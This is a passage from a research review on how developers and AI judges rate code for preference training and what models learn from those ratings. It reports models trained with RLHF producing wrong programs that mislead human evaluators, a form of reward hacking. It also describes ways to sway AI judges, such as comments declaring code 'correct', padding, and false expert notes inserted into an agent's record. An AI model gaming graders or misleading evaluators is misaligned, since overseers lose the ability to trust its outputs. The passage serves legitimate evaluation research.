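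The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. A tie earned half a point, so the security score doesn't mean that they picked the vulnerable program 40% of the time. Taking the half points out again gives a clearer picture:

| Property | Right | Called a tie | Wrong | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
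| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

On security, the developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program, but they saw no difference in about three-quarters of the pairs. On efficiency, they reported few ties and picked the slower program in one pair out of five. The efficiency errors do more direct harm in training, because a wrong choice trains the reward model to favour slow code, while a tie can be left out of the data. But if the labeling interface doesn't allow ties, raters who see no security difference have to choose on some other basis, such as which program looks tidier.

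The developers' confidence did not reveal any of this. They reported high or very high confidence in every category, and reported very high confidence more often on security than on efficiency.

The security differences were visible in the code to a reader who knew what to look for. Several language models of the time picked the repaired program in more than 97% of the same pairs. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that general programmers lack the specialist knowledge to spot the differences. Some of the ties may also be defensible, because an analyzer flags risky patterns, and a developer who judged a pattern harmless in that program and called the pair a tie would lose half a point.

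The correctness score may slightly overstate how well developers find bugs. In every correctness pair, a person wrote the correct program and a model wrote the incorrect one, so a developer could have scored well by recognising the human style without finding the bug. Both scores are also for the majority vote of three developers, whereas many preference datasets have one label per pair. If each developer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Leaving ties aside, the 93% for correctness would then mean about 84% for a single developer, and the 78% for efficiency about 70%. If developers tend to miss the same bugs, a single developer's score would be closer to the majority's.

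These developers also knew which property to look for. A rater asked only which program is better must also decide what matters. In another part of the study, developers chose which of two responses they would use for each of 309 programming tasks. Only 145 of the pairs had no conflicting preferences across three annotations.

### When a wrong answer explains itself well

Answers to programming questions come with explanations, which can mislead. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with the accepted human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They checked each sentence of ChatGPT's answers against the accepted answers, official documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52% of the 517 answers.

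Eleven students and one professional engineer then compared pairs of answers. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair. They could run code, search the web and read documentation, but they couldn't look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. All of them ran code from at least one answer.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. Picking ChatGPT's answers at random would have produced a wrong one about 62% of the time, because ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly. With only 56 comparisons, the gap between 62% and 77% could easily be chance. Still, if participants had been good at avoiding ChatGPT's wrong answers, the share of wrong answers among those they preferred should have been well below 62%. Overall,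 they chose a wrong answer over the accepted human one in about 27% of comparisons.

In most of these choices, participants seem to have missed the errors rather than noticed and accepted them. They failed to recognise an incorrect answer 39% of the time, and ten of the twelve named correctness as the main influence on their preferences. When asked why they had believed incorrect answers, seven pointed to ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the study found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors. With only twelve participants, the study could have missed a fairly strong link.

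Participants often missed errors that took a lot of work to check, for example because the code needed a full development environment or the relevant documentation was long. So besides permission to run code, raters need enough time and a setup that makes running it easy.

How often people prefer ChatGPT's answers overall seems to vary widely between studies. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers chose ChatGPT's answers over Stack Overflow's in 203 of 300 ratings (68%), about twice the rate that Kabir and colleagues found. They tended to rate ChatGPT's answers as more readable and informative. The preference was strongest for questions about understanding code, at 83%, so a different mix of questions may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

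### What raters see when the program runs

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, shows voters only the text of the answers. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for code that runs both models' programs. Voters can click through the web page or play the game that the code produces, and edit the code before they vote. Over five months, the platform collected 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code ran and the user had sent at least two messages. The voters were members of the public and 15 volunteer experts.

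For example, two programs that answer a request for a photo-gallery website both look plausible as source code, and it is hard to say which is better. When they run, one produces a working grid of images and the other clearly falls short.

Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with the program's output, including screenshots. Seeing the output made 13 of them more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, with three possible answers (either program or a tie). The votes therefore depend partly on things that are easier to see in the output than in the source. This evidence is indirect, because nobody voted on the same pair both with and without running it, so the study doesn't measure how often execution changes a person's mind.

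GPT-4o's largest gain was on diagrams, from 55.7% to 69.8%, and a diagram's appearance is a large part of its quality. A web page can look good even when its code is poor. A voter who sees an attractive login form may have less reason to read the code behind it, and a form that is open to attack works normally for an honest user. The study uses the votes themselves as the right answers, with no independent standard, so we can't tell from it whether people who run the programs choose the more correct one more often.

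Running a program also shows voters only the behaviour they happen to try. A voter who tests both versions of `second_largest` only on lists without a repeated maximum will see both work, and may then trust the documented one more than before.

### Copilot Arena and the two explanations for its rankings

In daily work, developers decide much faster than the participants in these studies. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The developer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both and keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, before the developer could have run either one in place.

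The researchers ranked the models by these votes and compared the result with other rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking. It ranged from −0.15 to 0.10 with three static benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of problems.

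With only ten models, a single model can change these correlations a lot. If two rankings are identical except that the top model in one is at the bottom of the other, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.45. Qwen-2.5-Coder did move a long way between rankings, doing much better on the static benchmarks than with Copilot Arena's users. Five of the ten models also had similar estimated strengths, so their order is partly luck. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.1 among ten models is about −0.6 to 0.7, and for 0.62 it is about 0 to 0.9. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two correlations could be due to which models were included.

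If the contrast is real, it has two possible explanations. One is that developers choose badly. In seven seconds, a developer can see whether a completion looks right and fits the surrounding style, but can seldom work through its edge cases. The developers in the study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues spent nearly seven minutes on each correctness pair and still failed to pick the correct program in a quarter of them. The agreement with Chatbot Arena also fits this explanation, because its voters judge from the text too and may be swayed by the same features.

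Chi and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the benchmarks leave out much of what developers need. Many benchmark problems resemble programming contests, but algorithm design made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. Most of the completions had to fit into a gap in existing code, and the users worked in 103 programming languages. A nearly correct answer also scores zero on a test suite, but a developer can sensibly accept ten lines with one wrong variable name and then fix the name.

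The researchers compared votes on front-end and back-end work with votes on algorithm design to see how much the task matters. Of the 90 win rates between models, 28 differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the two groups. When the researchers compared votes on Python with votes on all other languages, only 6 differed by that much. People evidently don't always prefer the same model for algorithms as for building websites. But the comparison uses only votes, so it doesn't show whether the voters were right about the code on either kind of task.

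Separating the explanations would require running tests on the completions that developers accepted, or tracking how much of the accepted code was still there weeks later. Chi and colleagues list this kind of persistence measure among the extensions they would like to see. Both explanations can also be true, with developers rewarding useful qualities that benchmarks don't measure while missing bugs that benchmarks detect.

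### Passing tests and following instructions

If benchmarks leave out something that people value, adding it to the benchmark score should bring the score closer to people's votes. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, tried this with instruction following. They gave 31 models programming problems with added requirements that a program can check, such as keeping every line under a certain length or using a particular format for documentation. They then combined two scores for each model:

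$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\mathrm{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Func}$$

$\mathrm{Func}$ is the share of the original problems on which the model's code passes the tests, and $\mathrm{IF}$ is the share of cases in which it follows a single added instruction. The researchers compared the result with the models' coding ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which are based on more than 800,000 votes.

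On practical programming tasks, the Pearson correlation was highest at $\alpha = 0.4$ and the rank correlation at $\alpha = 0.7$. In both cases, the mixture did clearly better than either score alone. Instruction following alone predicted the rank order on these tasks better than test results alone, by more than 0.1, but test results were the better predictor on contest problems.

The mixture was bound to do at least as well as either score alone, because the options included $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ and the researchers picked the best value for the same 31 models. Only the size of the improvement is therefore evidence, and it would be stronger evidence if the chosen $\alpha$ had also worked on new models. The best weight depends partly on how widely each score varies from model to model, and the two kinds of correlation give quite different weights, so $\alpha = 0.4$ does not mean that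 instruction following accounts for 40% of what people value.

The comparison is also between whole models. LMArena's voters hadn't seen the answers to these test problems, and most probably never asked for a maximum line length. Models that follow such instructions well may also be better at many other things that voters notice. The result supports the view that tests leave out something people reward. It also suggests that correctness affects their votes, since otherwise adding the test results wouldn't have helped. The comparison can't show how often an individual voter chose a program that fails over one that works.

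### Where experts have no common standard

Some aspects of code quality that tests don't measure may have no right answer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions intended to differ in style or design but not in correctness. One solution in each pair had more comments, was split into more functions, had lower computational complexity (its running time or memory use grew more slowly with input size), or was more readable by the researchers' own formula.

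The judges were 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. To qualify, they had to correctly answer all eight questions in a test on which program had more comments, was more modular or was more complex. In the main task, a note beside each pair of programs explained how they differed. Three judges rated each pair on a scale from 0, a strong preference for one program, to 5, a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option.

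Mokhova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between two experts' ratings of the same pair. In one pair, both programs generate Fibonacci numbers and one has a comment on nearly every step. One expert gave it a 5, in favour of the extra comments, and the other two gave it a 1. The three distances are 4, 4 and 0, for an average of 2.67. The averages over all pairs were:

| Difference between the programs | Average distance between two experts |
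|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

For comparison, two people who picked ratings from 0 to 5 at random would differ by $35/18$, or about 1.94, on average. The experts differed by at least that much on commenting, and by not much less on modularity. They may still have been careful. If one expert always wants more comments and another always wants fewer, each is consistent, but their ratings will be far apart on every pair.

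The result for complexity is more surprising, because how a program's running time grows is a mathematical fact, and the experts knew how the programs differed. They disagreed about how much the difference mattered. The researchers asked experts to explain their slight preferences, and 26 experts gave reasons covering 514 snippets. The researchers also examined 20 complexity pairs on which at least one expert had disagreed with GPT-5. Some judgments depended on assumptions that the problem statement didn't settle, such as whether to consider the average case or the worst case.

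For example, a simple version of quicksort is fast on most lists but very slow on some, while merge sort is reliably fast but usually needs extra memory. The better choice depends on the data and the machine, and the request may mention neither. This is the "hidden context" of the previous section, a connection Mokhova and colleagues also make. Two experts who would agree about a particular project can rate the same pair in opposite ways because they imagined different projects.

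A separate survey of 25 software engineers supports this. They said the importance of all four qualities depends on the requirements of the company and the project. A team can therefore have a definite standard for comments even though the profession has none, and whether code meets that standard can be as clear as whether it passes a test.

The benefit of better raters therefore depends on what they are judging. Correctness and speed have right answers, so giving raters more time, easy ways to run the code and measurements of running time should improve the labels. For security, a developer could hire specialists or show raters the analyzer's warnings. For comments and modularity, better-qualified raters still won't agree, and training on a narrow majority's taste can make the policy follow it even for teams with the opposite rule. A model given their rule would serve those teams better.

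## What do AI judges reward when they grade code?

In RLAIF, whatever the AI judge overlooks or overvalues carries over to the reward model. Judges can recognise security flaws that most developers miss, but some are more likely to pass a broken program if it contains the comment "correct code".

A judge that disagrees with developers may still be right about the code. Scoring language models by their agreement with developers would penalize the ones that noticed the flaws in the security comparisons described earlier. A judge could also agree with developers by sharing their mistakes, for example by preferring the documented `second_largest` without noticing its bug. We should therefore check a judge's verdicts on correctness against test results. Experts have no common standard for comments and program structure, so the best available reference there is what the code's users prefer.

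### How well judges predict developers' choices

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with developers using a framework called TRACE. It uses about 500 human choices from each of three settings: code completions from Copilot Arena, chat answers from Chatbot Arena, and code edits from EDIT-Bench, where users highlight some code, describe a change and choose between two models' versions. The 13 judges are seven general-purpose models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), four models fine-tuned for judging, and two reward models.

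The language models judged each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. Their instructions told them to ignore order and length, but many of their verdicts still changed with the order. The headline result, that the best judges beat chance by 6 to 18 percentage points, leaves those verdicts out. The researchers also report an overall accuracy that seems to count them as errors, since it falls as low as 19% on a choice between two options. From the two figures we can estimate how the judges would score if each unstable verdict earned half a point, as a tie would:

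| Setting | Best judge, stable verdicts only | Best judge, half a point for unstable verdicts | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 64.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 83.3% |
| Chat | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) | 63.7% (GPT-5 mini) | 70.0% |
| Edits | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 53.5% (Skywork Critic) | 66.7% |

Atla Selene 1, a fine-tuned judge, has the highest score in the chat column, but that score is based only on the roughly 36% of pairs where its verdict was stable. Skywork Critic scored highest of the 13 judges on edits, at 56.1%, but its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 62%, so there is little evidence that any of them could predict developers' choices of edits at all.

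The last column shows how often the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original user. This matters because a judge can't be expected to predict choices that other people can't. But these figures are based on only 30 examples per setting. The 66.7% for edits is 20 out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 81%. In chat, the best judge's stable verdicts were nearly as accurate as the annotators' majority choices.

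The researchers kept completion data only from cases in which the developer accepted the second completion, because people may accept the first without reading the other. This removes many careless votes, but also every case in which a developer read both and preferred the first.

The two reward models did poorly, but they have 0.4 and 2 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are little evidence about the reward models that developers train on today. The larger one's score of 60.8% on completions is probably too high. It scored 54.6% on the prompts that fitted into its context window and 100% on those that were too long. Perhaps truncation removed the completions, so the two scores were equal and a tie-breaking rule always picked the second completion, which was always the right answer in this dataset.

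### Which qualities judges weight differently

To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each setting. GPT-4o listed differences between the responses in a sample of pairs, three engineers explained their own preferences on 30 examples per setting, and a language model merged the results. GPT-5.1 then gave each pair a score $s_i$ on each criterion: −1 if the first response met it better, 1 if the second did, and 0 if there was no difference or if the score depended on the order. The researchers used these scores in a logistic regression:

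$$\ln\frac{P(\text{second preferred})}{P(\text{first preferred})} = c + \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

They fitted the model once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's choices. The coefficient $\beta_i$ measures how strongly criterion $i$ goes with being chosen, so subtracting the developers' coefficient from the judge's shows whether the judge gives the criterion more or less weight. When the researchers pooled the judges, eight criteria had significant gaps. Some of the larger gaps for individual judges were:

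| Setting | Criterion | Judge's coefficient minus developers' |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | GPT-5 +0.57, GPT-5 mini +0.52 |
| Completion | Explicitness and clarity | GPT-5 −0.50, GPT-5 mini −0.58 |
| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | GPT-5 +0.36, GPT-4o +0.30 |
| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | GPT-5 mini −0.63, o3-mini −0.74 |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | DeepSeek-R1 −0.53, Skywork Critic +0.49 |

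A gap of 0.36 means that a better explanation multiplies GPT-5's odds of choosing an answer by a factor about 1.4 times as large as the factor for a developer. Mittal and colleagues summarise the chat result as judges preferring longer explanations and humans preferring shorter ones. The criterion measures both clarity and detail, so it doesn't isolate length. Still, a reward model trained on these judges' labels would give explanation more weight than the people reading the answers want.

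In code completion, AI judges give more weight than developers do to functional alignment, which means that the code matches the expected behaviour. Mittal and colleagues describe this as overvaluing functional code, which is fair if developers' choices are the standard. But the judges may be better at picking code that works than developers who decide in seven seconds.

AI judges give extra weight to functional alignment, but we can't be sure this leads them to correct code more often, because GPT-5.1 scored functional alignment by reading the code. In one example, both completions implement a function that counts, for each day, how many preceding days had a stock price no higher than that day's. The first completion loops over every day, while the second sets the first day's value explicitly and starts the loop on the second day. GPT-5.1 rated the first higher on functional alignment because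 the second strayed from the "minimal functional pattern", which is a matter of style. Five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the first completion, while the developer chose the second. Running both completions against tests would show whether the judges' preference tracks correctness.

Some of the gaps between individual judges and the developers may not be real. The researchers found 35 significant gaps out of 390 combinations of judge and criterion, but at the 5% level about 20 would appear by chance even if there were no real gaps. Many of the 35 concern the same few criteria and point in the same direction, but that pattern could come from a shared error. For each criterion, every judge is compared with the same developer coefficient, which is estimated from about 500 choices but treated as exact in the test for individual judges. If that estimate is too low, all the judges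 will appear to overweight the criterion.

### Edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

Tests give a firmer standard for correctness. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem. They removed all the comments and asked language models whether each program was correct. Then they edited the programs in six ways that didn't change their behavior, and asked again.

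For Python, two of the judges accepted these percentages of the correct and incorrect programs:

| Edit | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: incorrect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Comment implying a novice author | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
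| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| One unused function added | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the incorrect programs even without edits. The comment declaring the code correct made both judges accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Claims of expertise had little effect on these two judges, while an admission of inexperience made them stricter. Renaming the variables to random letters raised acceptance, even though it makes a program harder to read.

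Most of these edits make the judge more lenient or stricter without greatly changing how well it separates correct programs from incorrect ones. GPT-4o accepted correct programs 48 percentage points more often than incorrect ones with no edit, and 43 points more often with the comment. So if every program had the comment, the judge would rank them almost as well as before.

In training, though, some outputs would carry the comment and others wouldn't. If the reward is GPT-4o's probability of accepting a program, adding the comment to an incorrect program raises the reward by 12 points on average, about a quarter of the gain from replacing the program with a correct one. With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge, the comment gains 25 points and a correct program gains 33. Adding the comment is also much easier to learn than writing correct programs, because the same words work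 on every problem.

Longer code had a similar effect. When the researchers added eight unused functions to each Python program, making it five to six times as long, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect programs instead of 37%, and 89% of the correct ones instead of 80%. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages. Longer variable names also raised acceptance, starting from names of two random letters.

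Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding helped only modestly. The average shift caused by the edits fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. But its accuracy on the unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected more correct programs. The researchers changed only the prompt, so Gemini still had to predict from reading each program whether it would pass its tests.

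### Position, labels and self-preference

Most preference training uses choices between two answers rather than judgments of one contest program at a time. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) studied pairs from CodeJudgeBench, a collection of 5,352 comparisons between a known correct answer and a known incorrect one. The tasks are writing code, repairing it, and predicting the right output for a test. The judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and an unspecified GPT model.

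With neutral prompts, the order of the answers alone clearly affected accuracy. On code-writing pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right 61% of the time when the correct answer came first and 44% when it came second. Qwen3-4B favored the second answer instead, and was right 68% of the time when the correct answer came first and 75% when it came second. No single correction for position therefore suits every judge. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did, works for a bias in either direction, but it turns many verdicts into near-ties and requires twice as many judgments.

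The researchers then added a note to the prompt describing each answer, such as "A refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" for the first and "The original, unrefined draft" for the second. The code stayed the same. From their accuracy figures for code writing, we can work out how often the judges chose the first answer:

| What the note says about the first answer | Qwen3-4B, first answer correct | Qwen3-4B, first answer incorrect | GPT, first answer correct |
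|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.5% | 24.6% | 80.0% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% | 34.5% | 89.2% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 33.2% | 88.9% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 28.3% | 84.2% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 26.1% | 79.9% |
| Rich formatting and engaging trivia | 64.0% | 20.2% | 76.5% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 57.6% | 19.8% | 70.0% |

The note about refinement made Qwen3-4B choose the first answer about 10 points more often whether or not it was correct. For GPT, the researchers report only cases where the first answer was correct. The same note raised GPT's accuracy by 9 points in those cases, but we can't tell how many more errors it would have made if the note had been attached to an incorrect answer.

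A note calling an answer extended and detailed made the judges choose it less often, by 10 points for both Qwen3-4B and GPT when the answer was correct. The note described the answer as long but didn't lengthen it, so this result may not contradict the other two studies, in which judges gave explanations more weight than people did and accepted padded programs more often. Language models may have learned that verbosity is a fault and mark an answer down when told it is long, yet still favor longer answers when nobody mentions length. If so, warning a judge about length could make it penalize long answers too much.

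Evidence about style is weaker. The researchers describe one of their notes as a test of preferences between programming styles, but the prompt they list for it contains only the claim that the first answer belongs to "minority groups". The notes about tone and formatting are closer to a test of style, but they too describe qualities the code may not have.

AI judges may also show self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own outputs. This would matter for RLAIF because developers may use the same model, or a close relative, as both judge and policy. Telling the judges that their own model family had written the first answer changed their accuracy on code writing very little, and GPT's accuracy on predicting test outputs fell by 3 points. But a judge could favour answers that resemble its own without being told who wrote them. Testing for that would require judges to compare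 their own code with code of equal quality from other models.

The two Qwen models are also weak judges. Across both orders, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right on only 53% of the code-writing pairs, so almost nothing except position and the notes guided its choices. When the note praised the first answer's confident tone, the model chose that answer 93% of the time when it was correct and 92% when it wasn't. Qwen3-4B was much more accurate, but it gave a usable verdict in only 49% of code-writing cases, and its scores exclude the rest.

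Repeating a judgment can't reveal this kind of bias. Without notes, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on 59% of the code-writing pairs. With the note about tone, that figure rose to 86%, because the note determined nearly every verdict. A developer who checked only whether the labels were repeatable would conclude that the biased judge was better.

### Newer judges and judges that run code

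Most of the judges so far date from 2024 and 2025. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested the somewhat newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet alongside GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked the models to judge whether the program met the requirement without running any code. The models frequently rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and fix the code, perhaps because asking for a fix suggests that something is wrong. A longer, more careful-looking judgment is therefore not necessarily a better training label.

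Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses the model's fix as evidence to check the judge's criticism. The filter runs the original program and the corrected version on tests and bases the verdict on the results, so it can overrule a complaint about a program that already passes.

Programs that inspect results directly also did better than an LLM judge on computer-use tasks, in which an AI agent operates applications. In 120 attempts, *OpenComputer* (2026) found that a hard-coded verifier matched the human verdict 113 times and the judge 95 times. The verifier could read the final state of a file or application. The judge worked from the agent's record of its reasoning and actions, which may not show that state, so we can't tell from this result how the judge would have done with the same access.

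In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models as judges. The models could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers recorded each judge's majority verdict over three runs. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and ran the judge three more times. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the dataset.

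In one case, an agent had copied 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When it was also given the expert's note, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and scored the work 0.70, a failing grade. Brown and colleagues used another language model to classify the harmful changes. It classified 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before overriding it.

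The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, but the correlations were weak (0.23 for Sonnet and 0.21 for Opus). This may be because difficult cases take more steps and their verdicts are easier to overturn. The correlation was negative for the two open models.

Judges changed fewer verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests for the solutions, than on tasks that were harder to check. The researchers suggest that executable tests may explain this, but they didn't measure how checkable each task was. On SWE-bench Verified, the note was also better at getting flawed work accepted than at getting correct work rejected, while the other four datasets showed the opposite. Accepting flawed work is the more worrying error when verdicts are used as rewards, because training then reinforces that work.

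Sonnet changed fewer verdicts than Opus on the two datasets where Sonnet had produced the work they judged. Brown and colleagues note that this is consistent with self-preference. Other differences between the two models could also explain it, because the judges didn't assess matched work by another author.

A policy in training can't normally write the judge's instructions, so it couldn't plant a false expert review there, but it does write the work being judged. When the researchers inserted the claim into the agent's own record instead, it still had roughly half the effect. Brown and colleagues didn't test renamed variables or comments such as "correct code", so it is unclear whether these edits, which misled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would also mislead the newer judges.

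## What happens to correctness when models are trained on preferences?

A flaw in people's or judges' preferences harms a trained model only if the model learns it. In a well-known 2024 experiment, reinforcement learning made a model's programs more convincing to people but hardly more correct. A later re-examination found serious faults in the set-up, which weaken one half of this result more than the other. Other researchers have removed raters' mistakes by training models on pairs of programs labelled by tests and tools, with effects on correctness ranging from a large gain to a small loss.

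### Programs that pass the tests people write

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models, far weaker than today's, on two tasks. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and then trained it further with PPO. APPS problems have 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

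Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward was therefore 1 for programs that passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 for all others, where the simplest tests were those that the starting model's programs passed most often. This verifier had very low test coverage, but it approximated a hurried human check fairly well. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the human evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between the evaluators' verdicts and full correctness.

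Ten computer science or electronic engineering students then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and earned more for correct judgments.

In the other task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Here Wen and colleagues did use learned reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments. A separate group of 35 evaluators had three minutes to evaluate each answer.

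| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. The last column compares the model's wrong outputs before and after training, and covers only the questions and problems it got wrong both times.

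The evaluators' notes and tests suggest how this happened in programming. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's only 26.8%, yet the evaluator caught only the starting model's error. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which made them harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their tests. These programs contained fewer expressions that might read past the end of a list, one of the first problems the evaluators looked for.

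The model didn't need any notion of an evaluator to learn this. A reward for passing easy tests favours programs that work on easy inputs, which are also the inputs people try when they are short of time.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's. With so few evaluators, though, the increase was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

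Wen and colleagues also trained a model with the same method but rewarded only programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged its output on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness went up, approval of wrong programs rose much less than before, and the evaluators' confidence matched the truth better. This suggests that the two-test reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. On the story questions, rewarding only correct answers meant that the reward ignored the arguments. As a side effect, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

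### Rewards that never saw the story

Two years later, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They had meant to build on the study but found problems while rerunning its code.

The worst problems were in the story task. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86–88% of the cut versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models scored the answer and argument using only the question and the two options, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

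Neither the model nor the reward could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model could learn little about correctness. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the original code, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The published starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

They then fixed one setting, the story questions with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and added chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. With these changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

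Because several things had changed at once, they also ran a version with the new model and prompting but without the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for most of the gain. But unlike in their rerun of the original code, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the prompting had already removed that decline, and they didn't test which. They count only falling accuracy as reward hacking, so a model that stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive doesn't qualify, even though its readers would be no better off.

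Wen and colleagues said the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. But their paper doesn't mention this and describes the training as standard practice. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human evaluators in the study could consult the story, though only for three minutes, while the reward model had nothing to check against.

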